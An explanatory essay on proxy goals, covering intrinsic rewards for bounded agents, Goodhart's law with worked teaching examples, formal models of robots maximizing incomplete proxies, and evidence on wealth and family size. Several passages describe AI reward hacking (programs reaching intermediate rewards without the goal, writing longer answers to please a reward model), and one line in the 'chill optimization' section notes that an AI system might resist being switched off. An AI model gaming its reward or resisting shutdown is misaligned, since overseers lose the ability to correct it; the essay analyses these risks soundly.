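*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested whether the benefit depends on the agent's limits. The researchers let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it acted at random, and the reward function made no difference. When it could plan eight steps ahead, it could always find a route to the worm, and a reward for eating was enough. Between these extremes, the added reward for doing something new helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning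 two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from rewards that differ from its designer's goals.

They also tested programs with other limits. The table gives the average number of worms per 10,000 steps, in runs of 200,000 steps. In the last column, the first row is for a bird that keeps track of where it has looked, and the other two rows are for the best possible bird that avoids the troublesome spot.

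| The program's limit | Rewarded for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't remember where it has looked | 0.1 | 745 | 1,153 |
| It can't tell two parts of a dark room apart | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| It doesn't realize that the wind from a fan depends on where the worm is | 335 | 806 | 826 |

The bird rewarded only for eating kept entering the dark room expecting to come out on the other side, but it came out on the side where it had entered. The best reward function penalized the bird for being in places where its predictions kept failing, so it took the long way around. The same penalty kept it away from the fan. A reward function tuned for either environment worked almost as well in the other.

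The researchers made this easier by choosing to reward features they expected to help, such as novelty and failed predictions. They also designed the bird's worlds, all of them tiny, to expose its limits. But they also tested a task they hadn't designed, in which a program swings a two-part arm upwards. Rewarding the program for the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail they tried except the coarsest.

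A standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advises programmers to reward what they want a program to achieve, not how they want it done. Barto also worked on the bird experiment, and he and his colleagues still consider this good advice for programmers who design rewards by intuition. They note that programs rewarded for intermediate steps have often learned to reach those steps without reaching the final goal. Their own reward functions came from extensive searches that selected against candidates that led to low fitness.

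### When the agent or its world changes

A want that corrects an agent's mistakes will cause new ones if the agent stops making the old ones. Suppose the agent with a *y* of 0.10 learns to estimate *D* perfectly. It will still accept any option that lowers its chance of success by less than ten percentage points, even though it now estimates that loss correctly.

In the effort example, learning more can make an agent worse off by the selector's objective. Suppose the agent that likes effort learns what its ancestors' experience implied and raises its estimate of the return from 6 to 8. Its liking for effort was based on the same experience, so it counts that experience twice and chooses an effort of 9. Its expected fitness falls from 32 to 31.5. An agent that wanted only offspring would, with the same knowledge, choose 8 and get 32.

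Over many generations, selection could weaken a want that is no longer needed. But individuals don't lose a want by learning why they have it. On Samuelson and Swinkels's account, wants are useful partly because they persist in this way. If a fear of snakes disappeared whenever someone felt sure that a swamp was safe, it couldn't protect people who were wrong.

Someone who does want what selection favoured can treat their urges as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a pregnant woman should take a sudden distaste for a food as a sign that it may be harmful, and they cite research that found toxins in some of the foods that provoke this distaste. They would not treat an urge to gain twenty pounds before winter as evidence in the same way, because most people no longer face the risk of starvation that made the urge useful.

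But people who want good food and sex for their own sake have no reason to stop wanting them when they learn that these wants evolved because they helped people leave descendants. Better reasoning helps them get what they want, and contraception lets them have sex without having children.

A change in the environment can have the same effect without any change in the agent. If the return on effort in the example fell permanently to 6, the agent's own estimate would be right and the ancestral information would be out of date. The agent would still choose an effort of 8, which would give it a fitness of 16, although an effort of 6 would give it 18. Similarly, if thirst no longer prevented the program on the grid from eating, the program would still have a reason to leave the food and go for a drink.

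Rayo and Robson accept that wants which served hunter-gatherers well may no longer do so, and mention contraception as an example. In a 2013 version of the paper, revised in 2014, they apply the model to the demographic transition, in which families became smaller as incomes rose. If people's other wants once led to more surviving children but now compete with having them, richer people could well have fewer. Another possible explanation is that parents have fewer children so that each will inherit more.

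## When pursuing a proxy harder stops serving the objective

Pursuing a proxy harder can also make it stop serving its objective, even when the agent's knowledge and surroundings stay the same. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for each dead one, and later for each tail. According to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, residents brought in thousands of tails, but live rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some people were breeding rats for the reward. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats, and the city's rat population surged.

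This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for the sake of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too sweeping. A measure can remain useful for quite a while after it becomes a target, and how long depends largely on what it leaves out.

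### A proxy that leaves something out

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between arithmetic (*a* hours) and writing (*b* hours), and the value of the pupils' education is √*a* + √*b*. The school authority tests only arithmetic and rewards the teacher for the scores, which rise with *a*. The teacher starts with one hour of arithmetic a week.

| Hours of arithmetic | Hours of writing | Value of the education |
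|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, a little more arithmetic adds three times as much value as the writing it replaces. At five hours of arithmetic it adds the same amount, and at nine hours only a third as much. Going from five hours to nine lowers the total value by 0.47, and giving up the last hour of writing lowers it by another 0.84. The pupils still learn something from the tenth hour of arithmetic, so the harm comes entirely from the writing they miss.

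A teacher who wants only high scores makes no mistake by spending all ten hours on arithmetic. The teacher wants exactly what the authority rewards, so there is no selection gap either. The mismatch is between what the authority rewards and the education it intends. But a parent who taught a child at home and used the same test as a guide would have a pursuit gap after five hours, because the parent's own objective is education.

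Something similar may happen among marsupials. Some give birth to more young than they have teats, so the newborns race for a place. One observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. *Dead rats* suggests that speed is the mother's proxy for health, and that a weak infant with strong forearms can beat a healthier one that has put its energy into growing its whole body.

### The general model

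*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a robot to change the world. The person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's proxy counts only some of them. A state *s* is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the constraint function *C* rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The robot can take any route through the feasible states as long as it eventually maximizes the proxy.

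If the robot settles in one state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could increase its score by lowering one of them and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

This isn't always bad for the person, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that guarantees harm. Their condition is that for every level of true utility *u*, the set of states with

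*C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

is compact, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you change the world enough in any direction, you reach something either unaffordable or worse than *u*. When this holds, and at least one uncounted attribute can fall low enough, maximizing the proxy pushes true utility below any level you care to name. When it doesn't hold, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can maximize while true utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

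Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

which is roughly the gain in true utility from spending one more unit of resources on it. If each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then the condition holds, given some further assumptions about the form of *U* and *C*. In the teacher's case, the sensitivity of arithmetic is 1/(2√*a*), and the test is a good guide as long as this exceeds the sensitivity of writing.

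In one simulated example, a website ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the website optimized the proxy, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

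If no attribute can go below zero, the best ranking has 5 units of each of the four attributes, for a total of 20. A ranking that maximizes only revenue and engagement has about 7.07 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The numbers are invented, so the simulation shows how a ranking system could do harm but doesn't estimate how much harm real ones do.

### Worse than the best, or worse than before

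In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In one example, true utility is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the agent started with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

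Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why the agent does harm in only one. The theorem is still true because it also requires that some attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, and beauty can't fall that far here. So compactness alone doesn't show that a proxy will do harm in practice.

Starting from 2 units of each, the agent could first use up its spare resources and reach 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total of 6. Going on from there to 4.25 would be a mistake, even though the agent would still be better off than at the start. So whether an agent has pursued a proxy too far depends on whether we compare the result with the starting point or with stopping sooner.

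Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes any true utility that has a floor. Proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, the value of the pupils' education can't go below zero, but it still falls from 4.47 to 3.16.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one uncounted attribute above its lowest level. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some uncounted attribute is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then makes things worse.

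The table shows whether each condition holds in the examples so far and in a new one where neither does. In the new example, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only *y*.

| Case | Start | End | Best possible | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, from 1 hour of arithmetic | 4.00 | 3.16 | 4.47 | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher, from no arithmetic | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4.47 | Yes | No |
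| Happiness and beauty, from 3 of each | 6.00 | 4.25 | 6.64 | Yes | Yes |
| Happiness and beauty, from 2 of each | 4.00 | 4.25 | 6.64 | Yes | No |
| *x* + 2*y*, from 2 of each | 6.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | No | No |

Neth measures the damage in the first row as a loss of 1.31 compared with the best possible outcome and 0.84 compared with the start. If the authority could measure and reward education directly, doing so would be worth any cost up to 1.31.

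Actual Balance nearly assumes the conclusion, since under it losing some uncounted attribute would be worse than the status quo. The substantive step is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that a thorough enough agent will reduce that attribute to its minimum. Neth stresses that the proof describes only where the process ends, and that how soon things get worse depends on the route the agent takes. For example, a teacher who can never get past five hours of arithmetic does no harm.

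### Several proxies in balance

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that each human goal is a different proxy for evolutionary fitness, and that these goals track fitness better when balanced than when a person pursues one to excess. They point to separate brain circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and describe addiction as the system getting stuck on one goal. The paper is a short commentary and doesn't measure fitness.

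Their claim holds in the teacher's case, but only for some kinds of balance. Suppose the authority starts testing writing as well. If it rewards *a* + *b*, every timetable earns 10, so the teacher has no reason to choose the best one. If it rewards 1.1*a* + *b*, the teacher will again spend all ten hours on arithmetic.

Suppose the reward for each subject grows more slowly as the hours increase. Even if the authority gives arithmetic twice the weight it deserves, by rewarding 2√*a* + √*b*, the teacher will choose eight hours of arithmetic and two of writing. The value of the education is then 4.24, which is better than the 4.00 at the start and much better than 3.16. So a second proxy helps most when the pull of each weakens as the agent gets more of it. Hunger and thirst usually work this way, because eating and drinking relieve them.

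Balancing several proxies can't protect something that none of them measures. Suppose science matters as much as each of the other two subjects but has no test, and the teacher starts with one hour each of arithmetic and writing and eight of science. The value of the education is 4.83. Balanced pursuit of the two tests leads the teacher to spend five hours each on arithmetic and writing and none on science. The value falls to 4.47, which is still higher than the 3.16 from teaching arithmetic alone. Neth also warns that a set of proxies may miss something important.

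### When the top scores are errors

A proxy can also fail when raising it displaces nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure, *M*, as the goal, *G*, plus a discrepancy, ξ:

*M* = *G* + ξ.

Pursuing the measure *M* harder means accepting only higher and higher values of it. If the discrepancies between *M* and the goal *G* follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones are extremely rare, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge differences in the goal, *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the top values of *M*.

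Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants whose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The test measures ability perfectly, except that one random applicant gets 100 extra points by mistake. If the employer hires the top 100 scorers, their average ability will be about 9.5. If the employer hires only the top scorer, that person's expected ability is 5. Selecting harder makes the result much worse, though no worse than hiring at random. As long as errors are unrelated to ability, hiring everyone above some score can't do worse on average than hiring at random. It can do worse only if high scores come at the expense of ability or go with something that lowers it.

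*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimizing a proxy stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between proxy and goal, but becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) identifies a benign case in which the proxy's correlation with the goal weakens among the top scorers, but selecting on the proxy still maximizes the goal. A weakening correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that a proxy has become harmful.

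### Other ways a proxy can fail

When the teacher overdoes arithmetic, the formula that relates arithmetic to education stays the same. A change in the environment can alter that formula, so a proxy can fail without anyone pursuing it harder. Suppose the teacher schedules five hours of each subject, and calculators then make arithmetic worthless. Education is now worth only √*b*, where *b* is the hours of writing. The old timetable yields 2.24, while ten hours of writing would yield 3.16. Contraception similarly weakened the link between sex and children.

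A bad measure, by contrast, never tracked the objective. If arithmetic had always been worthless, even the second hour of it would have made things worse.

Pursuing the proxy less hard can help distinguish these cases. A teacher who has gone too far can return to five hours and get back to 4.47. Once calculators have arrived, returning to an earlier timetable won't restore that value. If the measure was a bad one, raising it never helped.

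A proxy can fail for several reasons at once. *Dead rats* argues that even random change tends to break proxies, because a proxy can reflect only a limited range of conditions, while the possible future conditions are endless. Pursuing a proxy also leads agents towards the conditions in which it fails. In Hanoi, for example, the reward for rat tails gave people a reason to breed rats.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

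| Mechanism | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It correlates imperfectly with the goal | A basketball team that picks players by height alone misses better, shorter ones |
| Extremal | Its relation to the goal is different at extreme values | The teacher's tenth hour of arithmetic costs more than it adds |
| Causal | Raising it doesn't cause the goal to rise | A program writes longer answers because informative answers tend to be long |
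| Adversarial | Someone games it | Residents of Hanoi breed rats for their tails |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency*, and the one about long answers comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies the effects of optimizing a learned proxy for the score researchers care about. Neth notes that true performance in those experiments followed a curve similar to the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, so the pattern also occurs outside toy models.

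### When a proxy is safe to maximize

Maximizing a proxy is safe if it also leads to the best state by the true objective. This is the case in the last row of the table of Neth's conditions, where a unit of resources always does more good when spent on what the proxy counts.

Pursuing a proxy harder is also safe if the agent can raise the proxy only by doing what the objective requires. Biologists use the term "index signal" for a signal that an animal can't fake. But it is easy to misjudge which signals can't be faked. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, and biologists often regard the red pigments as honest signs of fitness. According to *Dead rats*, some male fish have evolved other pigments that may be easier to make, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment.

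Another safeguard is to protect whatever the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the attributes left out stay fixed, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. Suppose the teacher starts with one hour of arithmetic, four of writing and five unused, and the authority forbids any cut in writing. The teacher then maximizes test scores by teaching six hours of arithmetic, and the value of the education rises from 3 to 4.45, almost the best possible. However, it is difficult to know everything that needs protection.

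A person can also keep changing the proxy so that it counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works for small enough steps, but only if the robot never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the robot could destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy doesn't count for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only policy that guarantees no loss is to switch the robot off immediately. Neth objects that the method also requires measuring every attribute's sensitivity, and someone who could do that might not need a proxy.

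Weaker rewards can limit the damage. Suppose the teacher cares about education as well as the reward, and the reward is worth 0.1 for each hour of arithmetic on the same scale. The teacher will choose about seven hours, which gives an education worth 4.38. If the reward is ten times as large, the teacher will choose about 9.8 hours, and the education's value drops to 3.56. Economists have repeatedly found in their models that the best incentive is weaker when people can distort the measure. *Dead rats* gives this as the reason so many firms pay fixed wages. One company that paid its typists by the keystroke apparently found them tapping the same key over and over during lunch.

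Neth advises choosing the best proxy available, pursuing it until true utility starts to fall, and then looking for a better proxy and starting again. He calls this "chill optimization". It requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, which the authority might get by reading some of the pupils' essays each month.

Stopping once true utility starts to fall may not lead to the best outcome, and true utility could fall from the first step. The decline could also have another cause, and an AI system might resist being switched off. The damage can also take time to appear. If the authority notices the decline only when the teacher has reached nine hours of arithmetic, all the gains are already lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for changing proxies has a similar limit, because it holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take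 to react.

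## Descendants: wealth, family size and long-run reproductive success

Wealth may be a proxy goal that no longer serves reproductive success. In many pre-industrial societies, richer men had more children than poorer ones. But in 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining pointed out that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains human social behaviour by natural selection.

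Liu and Lummaa (2013) recount that his challenge drew evolutionary biologists to the demographic transition, in which death rates and then birth rates fall as a country develops. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, families in most European countries began to shrink in the later 19th century, from typically more than five children per mother to fewer than three. People had fewer children just as they became able to afford more. In *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, Lam (2003) suggests that this is the hardest fact for a model of human fertility to explain.

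A small family may produce more grandchildren than a large one, so none of this proves that people leave fewer descendants than they could.

### When some children count for more

Where parents can pass on wealth, they can't maximize both the number of their children and the wealth of each. Rogers (1995), in *For Love or Money*, concludes that it makes no sense to equate fitness with the number of children, because parents with many children may end up with fewer descendants than parents with fewer but richer ones. For example, if a farmer divides his land among four children and each can afford to raise only one child, he has four grandchildren. If his neighbour divides the same amount of land between two children who have three each, she has six.

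Counting grandchildren doesn't always solve the problem, because some grandchildren may be in a much better position than others. Bergstrom gives the example of primogeniture, the custom by which the eldest child or son inherits everything. He gives each type of descendant a value that reflects how many descendants that type leaves in the long run. A parent's success is then the sum of their children's values.

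Suppose every landholder has four children, one of whom inherits the land, and every landless person has two children, both landless. The table shows how many descendants one landholder and one landless person would have.

| Generation | From a landholder | From a landless person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Grandchildren | 10 | 4 | 2.50 |
| Great-grandchildren | 22 | 8 | 2.75 |
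| Great-great-grandchildren | 46 | 16 | 2.88 |

The ratio approaches three, so an heir should count as much as three landless children. The same answer comes from a short equation. Let a landless person have a value of 1 and a landholder a value of *H*. Each parent supplies half of a child's genes, so

*H* = ½(*H* + 3 × 1),

which gives *H* = 3. A landholder with one heir and one landless child therefore does as well in the long run as a labourer with four landless children (3 + 1 = 4).

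But the landholder would do better still by having another landless child, because the heir gets the whole estate anyway. Inherited wealth favours small families only if each extra child takes enough away from the others.

### Where wealth buys wives and land

Among the Kipsigis of rural Kenya, men pay bridewealth to marry and can have several wives. Richer families have much greater reproductive success. But the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found that people still limit the size of their families to leave their sons well provided for, according to the UC Davis news item *For money or love*. She concluded that material motives can be prominent even where richer people have more children.

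The Kipsigis parents may also serve the selector's objective, because a son with no property will struggle to marry. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, review research on East African herding peoples, among whom brothers compete for the wealth they need to marry. Men with many brothers tended to have fewer children. Daughters don't inherit, and having more sisters either made no difference or helped.

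A land reform in rural Ethiopia provided a natural experiment. In families that still passed on land by inheritance, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. Where the government had redistributed the land, the number of siblings made little difference. This is good evidence that younger brothers did worse because the inheritance was divided.

The trade-off Rogers describes is therefore real in some societies. But parents have usually dealt with it by favouring some of their children, as in primogeniture, rather than by having fewer. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest this is because parents can't know which children will survive or be fit to inherit, so having extra children helps.

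In societies with high birth and death rates, child mortality is often higher in large families, but rarely by enough to cancel out the extra births. Of the studies in the review that found higher mortality, only one found that the mothers with the most births had fewer surviving children than mothers with somewhat fewer births. Poverty may make this increase in mortality larger. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a study of three generations of Finns in the 18th and 19th centuries, found that extra births led to more grandchildren more reliably in landowning families than in landless ones.

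Comparisons between families can mislead in both directions. Rich parents can afford more children and better care for each, which makes large families look less harmful to children than they are. Parents who lose a child may have another to replace it, which has the opposite effect. Biologists avoid these problems in birds by moving chicks between nests, an experiment nobody can run on people. Kestrels given extra chicks raised more young that season, but the parents were more likely to die, so they had fewer young over their lives.

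### Do richer people have more children today?

How money relates to number of children depends on whether it is measured as income or net worth (assets minus debts), and on who earns it. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* (Stulp, Sear and colleagues, 2016) used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, an American survey that followed 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964. The study excluded some groups, such as the military sample, and compared each remaining person's typical income and net worth over the years with their number of surviving children at age 45 or later. It adjusted for education, religion, region and several other differences.

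| Group | People with higher incomes had | People with higher net worth had |
|---|---|---|
| White women | Fewer children | More children |
| Black women | Fewer children | No clear difference |
| Hispanic women | Fewer children | No clear difference |
| White men | More children | No clear difference |
| Hispanic men | More children | No clear difference |
| Black men | Fewer children | More children |

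Vining appears to be right if we look only at women's incomes, but wrong if we look only at white men's.

Having children may lower women's incomes, so Stulp and colleagues tested whether income and net worth in one year predicted a birth in later years. Among white women, a low income in the year before the interview went with a higher chance of a birth, but income two or three years earlier mostly did not predict one. This suggests that pregnancy and unpaid leave reduced their earnings. Net worth in the preceding three years predicted a first or second birth. Among black and Hispanic women, a higher income two years earlier predicted becoming a mother.

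The survey has weaknesses. Its measure of income leaves out partners, who often pay much of the cost of a child, and men reported 7% fewer surviving children than women did, probably because some didn't mention children from earlier relationships. Stulp and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. In Sweden, where parental leave is generous and a mother's pay during it depends on her previous earnings, women with higher incomes are more likely to become mothers.

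Studies that follow people over time mostly find that wealth increases fertility, according to Stulp and Barrett's 2015 review, *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*. More recent research in parts of northern Europe points the same way. The demographer Martin Kolk added up the income that Swedes born from 1940 to 1970 had received by age 50. The Institute for Family Studies' *A changing relationship* reports that the old tendency for women with higher incomes to have fewer children appears to be changing in Sweden. In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk speculates that a positive link will emerge in more countries this century.

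The institute, an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, also cites Dutch records from 2008 to 2022 in *More money, more babies, part 3*. In those records, the highest-earning women had birth rates 60% above those of the poorest. However, birth rates over a few years don't measure completed family size, and some high earners may have been having children they had put off.

More education can go with smaller families even where higher income does not. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) reports that women with only primary education had the most children throughout the period it covers. Those born in 1959 averaged 2.8 children, compared with about two for everyone born that year.

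In poorer countries, a household's wealth may reflect both its ability to afford children, which should raise fertility, and its access to paid work and markets, which may lower it (Hackman and Hruschka, 2020, *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*). Common measures of wealth mix the two, because a family that owns a television and a refrigerator probably lives near good jobs. Hackman and Hruschka therefore measured farm wealth separately for more than half a million women.

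So Vining's observation doesn't hold everywhere, even in modern societies. But richer people can have more children than poorer people and still have fewer than the number that would leave them the most descendants. Stulp and Barrett think fertility does fall below that number.

### Do small families pay off later?

If people in rich countries have few children as a long-run strategy, they should eventually have as many descendants as people who have more children. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), using records of 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They traced 96% of these people, and their registered descendants, up to 2009.

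In the study, people who grew up in families of one or two children had better school marks than those from families of seven or more, by about a third of a standard deviation, and higher incomes, by about a fifth. They were also more likely to go to university. These advantages were greatest in families that were already well off, and many of them lasted, in weaker form, for two more generations.

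But after the first generation, the descendants of small families were no more likely than those of large families to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and they didn't have more children. The sons and daughters of richer parents had more children than those of poorer parents, mainly because fewer of the sons stayed childless, but this difference disappeared in the next generation.

Goodman and colleagues then examined how the number of children people in the cohort had was related to their number of descendants. By 2009, the generations overlapped, so a simple count would have favoured families who had children young. The researchers instead estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, using national birth rates for people of the same age, sex and number of children. They weighted these future births by how closely the descendant was related to the cohort member: 1/2 for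 a child, 1/4 for a grandchild, and so on. Someone with six living grandchildren, each expected to have one more child, would score 6 × 1 × 1/4 = 1.5 for them.

The score rose in an almost straight line across the whole range of numbers of children, for people from rich and poor backgrounds alike. If a moderate number were best, the score would have levelled off or fallen at higher numbers. People in the cohort had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have given them the highest score.

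Parents of large families did well on this measure too. They had more children, and those children scored slightly higher than children from small families, much as in the Swiss parish records that Young and colleagues studied.

Poorer families had more great-grandchildren by 2009 because each generation started having children a year or so earlier. Shorter generations could help a growing family spread faster, but a family line that averages fewer than about 2.1 children per woman will shrink, and shorter generations make it shrink sooner.

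In this study, number of children explained 71% of the variation in the final score, compared with 28% in the Swiss records. Much of the difference is probably because the outcome was measured much sooner. Most of the people who contributed to the score were the cohort's grandchildren and great-grandchildren, whose number depended heavily on how many children the cohort had.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that small families were a successful long-run strategy in 20th-century Sweden, but it is observational. People who had five children may have been healthier than those who had one, or keener on family life, and may have passed these traits on. Family size runs in families, but often weakly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites early research on the British upper classes, in which the correlation between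 mothers' and daughters' numbers of children ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Inheritance of this kind could hide some of the disadvantage of a large family, but it would have to hide a great deal for small families to have actually led to more descendants.

Having fewer children could also lead to more descendants in the long run under conditions that the Swedes didn't face. A wealthy family might be better able to survive a famine or flee a war, and the researchers' use of national birth rates doesn't account for this advantage. But suppose one couple has two children, another has four, and both family lines otherwise grow at the same rate. After a disaster, the smaller line would have more survivors only if each of its members was more than twice as likely to survive.

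### Why people have small families

Small families don't seem to lead to more descendants, so they must have another explanation. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposes that selection gave people a desire for wealth and status because people with wealth and status used to raise more surviving children. Now jobs that require years of education give parents a reason to spend almost without limit on each child, even though nearly all children would survive if their parents spent much less.

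*An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility* (Kaplan and Lancaster, 2003) treats skills, knowledge and strength as "embodied capital" that parents can invest in, as they might invest in land. Other changes have made children more expensive. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder note that children used to contribute by working and that grandparents and other relatives used to help more with their care.

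The Swedish results fit this explanation well. Having few children made descendants more successful in school and at work, but didn't give them more descendants of their own. Parents would accept that trade-off if they wanted successful children, but not if they only wanted descendants.

Lawson and Mace (2010) found that in Britain, poorer mothers felt the most financial strain when going from one child to two, but richer and better-educated mothers felt the most strain from each child after the second. This makes sense if richer and better-educated mothers expect to spend more on each child. The American survey is also consistent with this, because higher net worth predicted a first and second birth but not a third.

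Mongolia shows how quickly the relation between wealth and family size can change. The country moved suddenly from a Soviet-style economy to private ownership. Oxford University's *Study reveals 'women are driven by status and wealth'* (2014) describes research by Alexandra Alvergne and Virpi Lummaa on about 9,000 women. Women in richer households had more children among the older women but fewer among the younger ones, for whom the effect was three times as strong in cities as in remote areas. Women in the richest households started using contraception before their first child or after one or two, while those in the poorest waited until they had three to five.

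Alvergne concludes that women's main objective seems to be wealth and status. The evidence that behaviour changed is better than the evidence for that motive. Women might want a good income for comfort, security or their children's sake, and any of these reasons would lead them to finish their education first. Some of the younger women had also not finished having children by the 2003 survey, so part of the difference may be due to delayed births.

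Another explanation is contraception, which weakened the link between sex and children. Families probably couldn't have become so small so easily without it. But European families started getting smaller long before the contraceptive pill, and contraception doesn't determine how many children people want. If children were only a by-product of sex, most people who could prevent them would presumably have none. Stulp and colleagues observe that most Americans have at least one child even though children are very expensive, which suggests that many people want to be parents.

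Parents don't seem to be aiming for a large number of descendants. In the American survey, about twice as many white people had exactly two children as would be expected if everyone had the same underlying birth rate and family sizes differed only by chance. Fewer than expected had just one child. Couples are also more likely to have a third child if their first two are of the same sex, which is easy to understand if parents want both a son and a daughter, but harder to understand if they want as many grandchildren as possible.

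Culture may partly explain why two-child families are popular. People may copy their friends' family sizes, or want whatever number seems normal. White, black and Hispanic Americans differ in when they have children and how many they have, and these differences don't simply follow wealth. White Americans were the richest of the three groups and had the fewest children.

If people copied only their parents, though, small families should become rarer over time. Suppose half of all couples have four children, the other half have two, and all the children grow up to have as many children as their parents did. Two-thirds of the next generation will come from large families, and four-fifths of the one after that. For small families to spread, people must also learn from others, such as teachers, friends and people they admire. A cultural explanation must also account for why most people copy families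 with two children rather than four. The rising cost of education could be the reason, so culture and the desire for success may together explain the spread of small families.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* distinguishes how low fertility began from how it spread and what maintains it. The most plausible explanation may well differ for each. In Europe, for example, parents who wanted better-educated children could have started the trend, and others could have followed because small families had become normal. The Swedish and American evidence doesn't show how much each process contributed.

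Some people have few children because they can't afford more. *Fertility Postponement, Economic Uncertainty, and the Increasing Income* (van Wijk, 2024) reports that most research on individuals finds that men and women in insecure economic positions are less likely to have a first child. A couple who wait for steady jobs before having a baby may end up with fewer children than they want. Their small family would then be weak evidence of how much they value descendants.

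### Could people sustain more descendants?

In modern Sweden, most people could probably have left more descendants than they did. A person who has 1.7 children passes on 0.85 copies of each gene on average, because each child inherits half of the parent's genes. Someone with four children passes on two copies, and Swedish families of that size kept this advantage in later generations. Sweden has an unusually strong welfare state, so large families might disadvantage their descendants more in countries where poor parents get less help.

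Goodman and colleagues counted only direct descendants, so they left out any extra nieces and nephews that people with small families helped their brothers and sisters to have. It takes two of these to make up for each child forgone, so someone who has two children instead of six would have to add eight. Very few people can have done that in a population that averages 1.7 children per person.

Bergstrom proposed that people's wants for goods, wealth and children are balanced so that they roughly maximize descendants in the long run, though he didn't expect the hypothesis to be entirely right. It may have been nearly true under the conditions in which those wants evolved, but it was far from true in 20th-century Sweden.

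However, the number of children who go on to reproduce has fallen less than the number of births, because many more children now survive. In the Finnish families studied in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure*, mothers had about two children who went on to have children themselves, both before and after families became smaller. Mothers with more births still usually had more such children than other mothers of their time, so the Finns were leaving fewer than the new conditions allowed.

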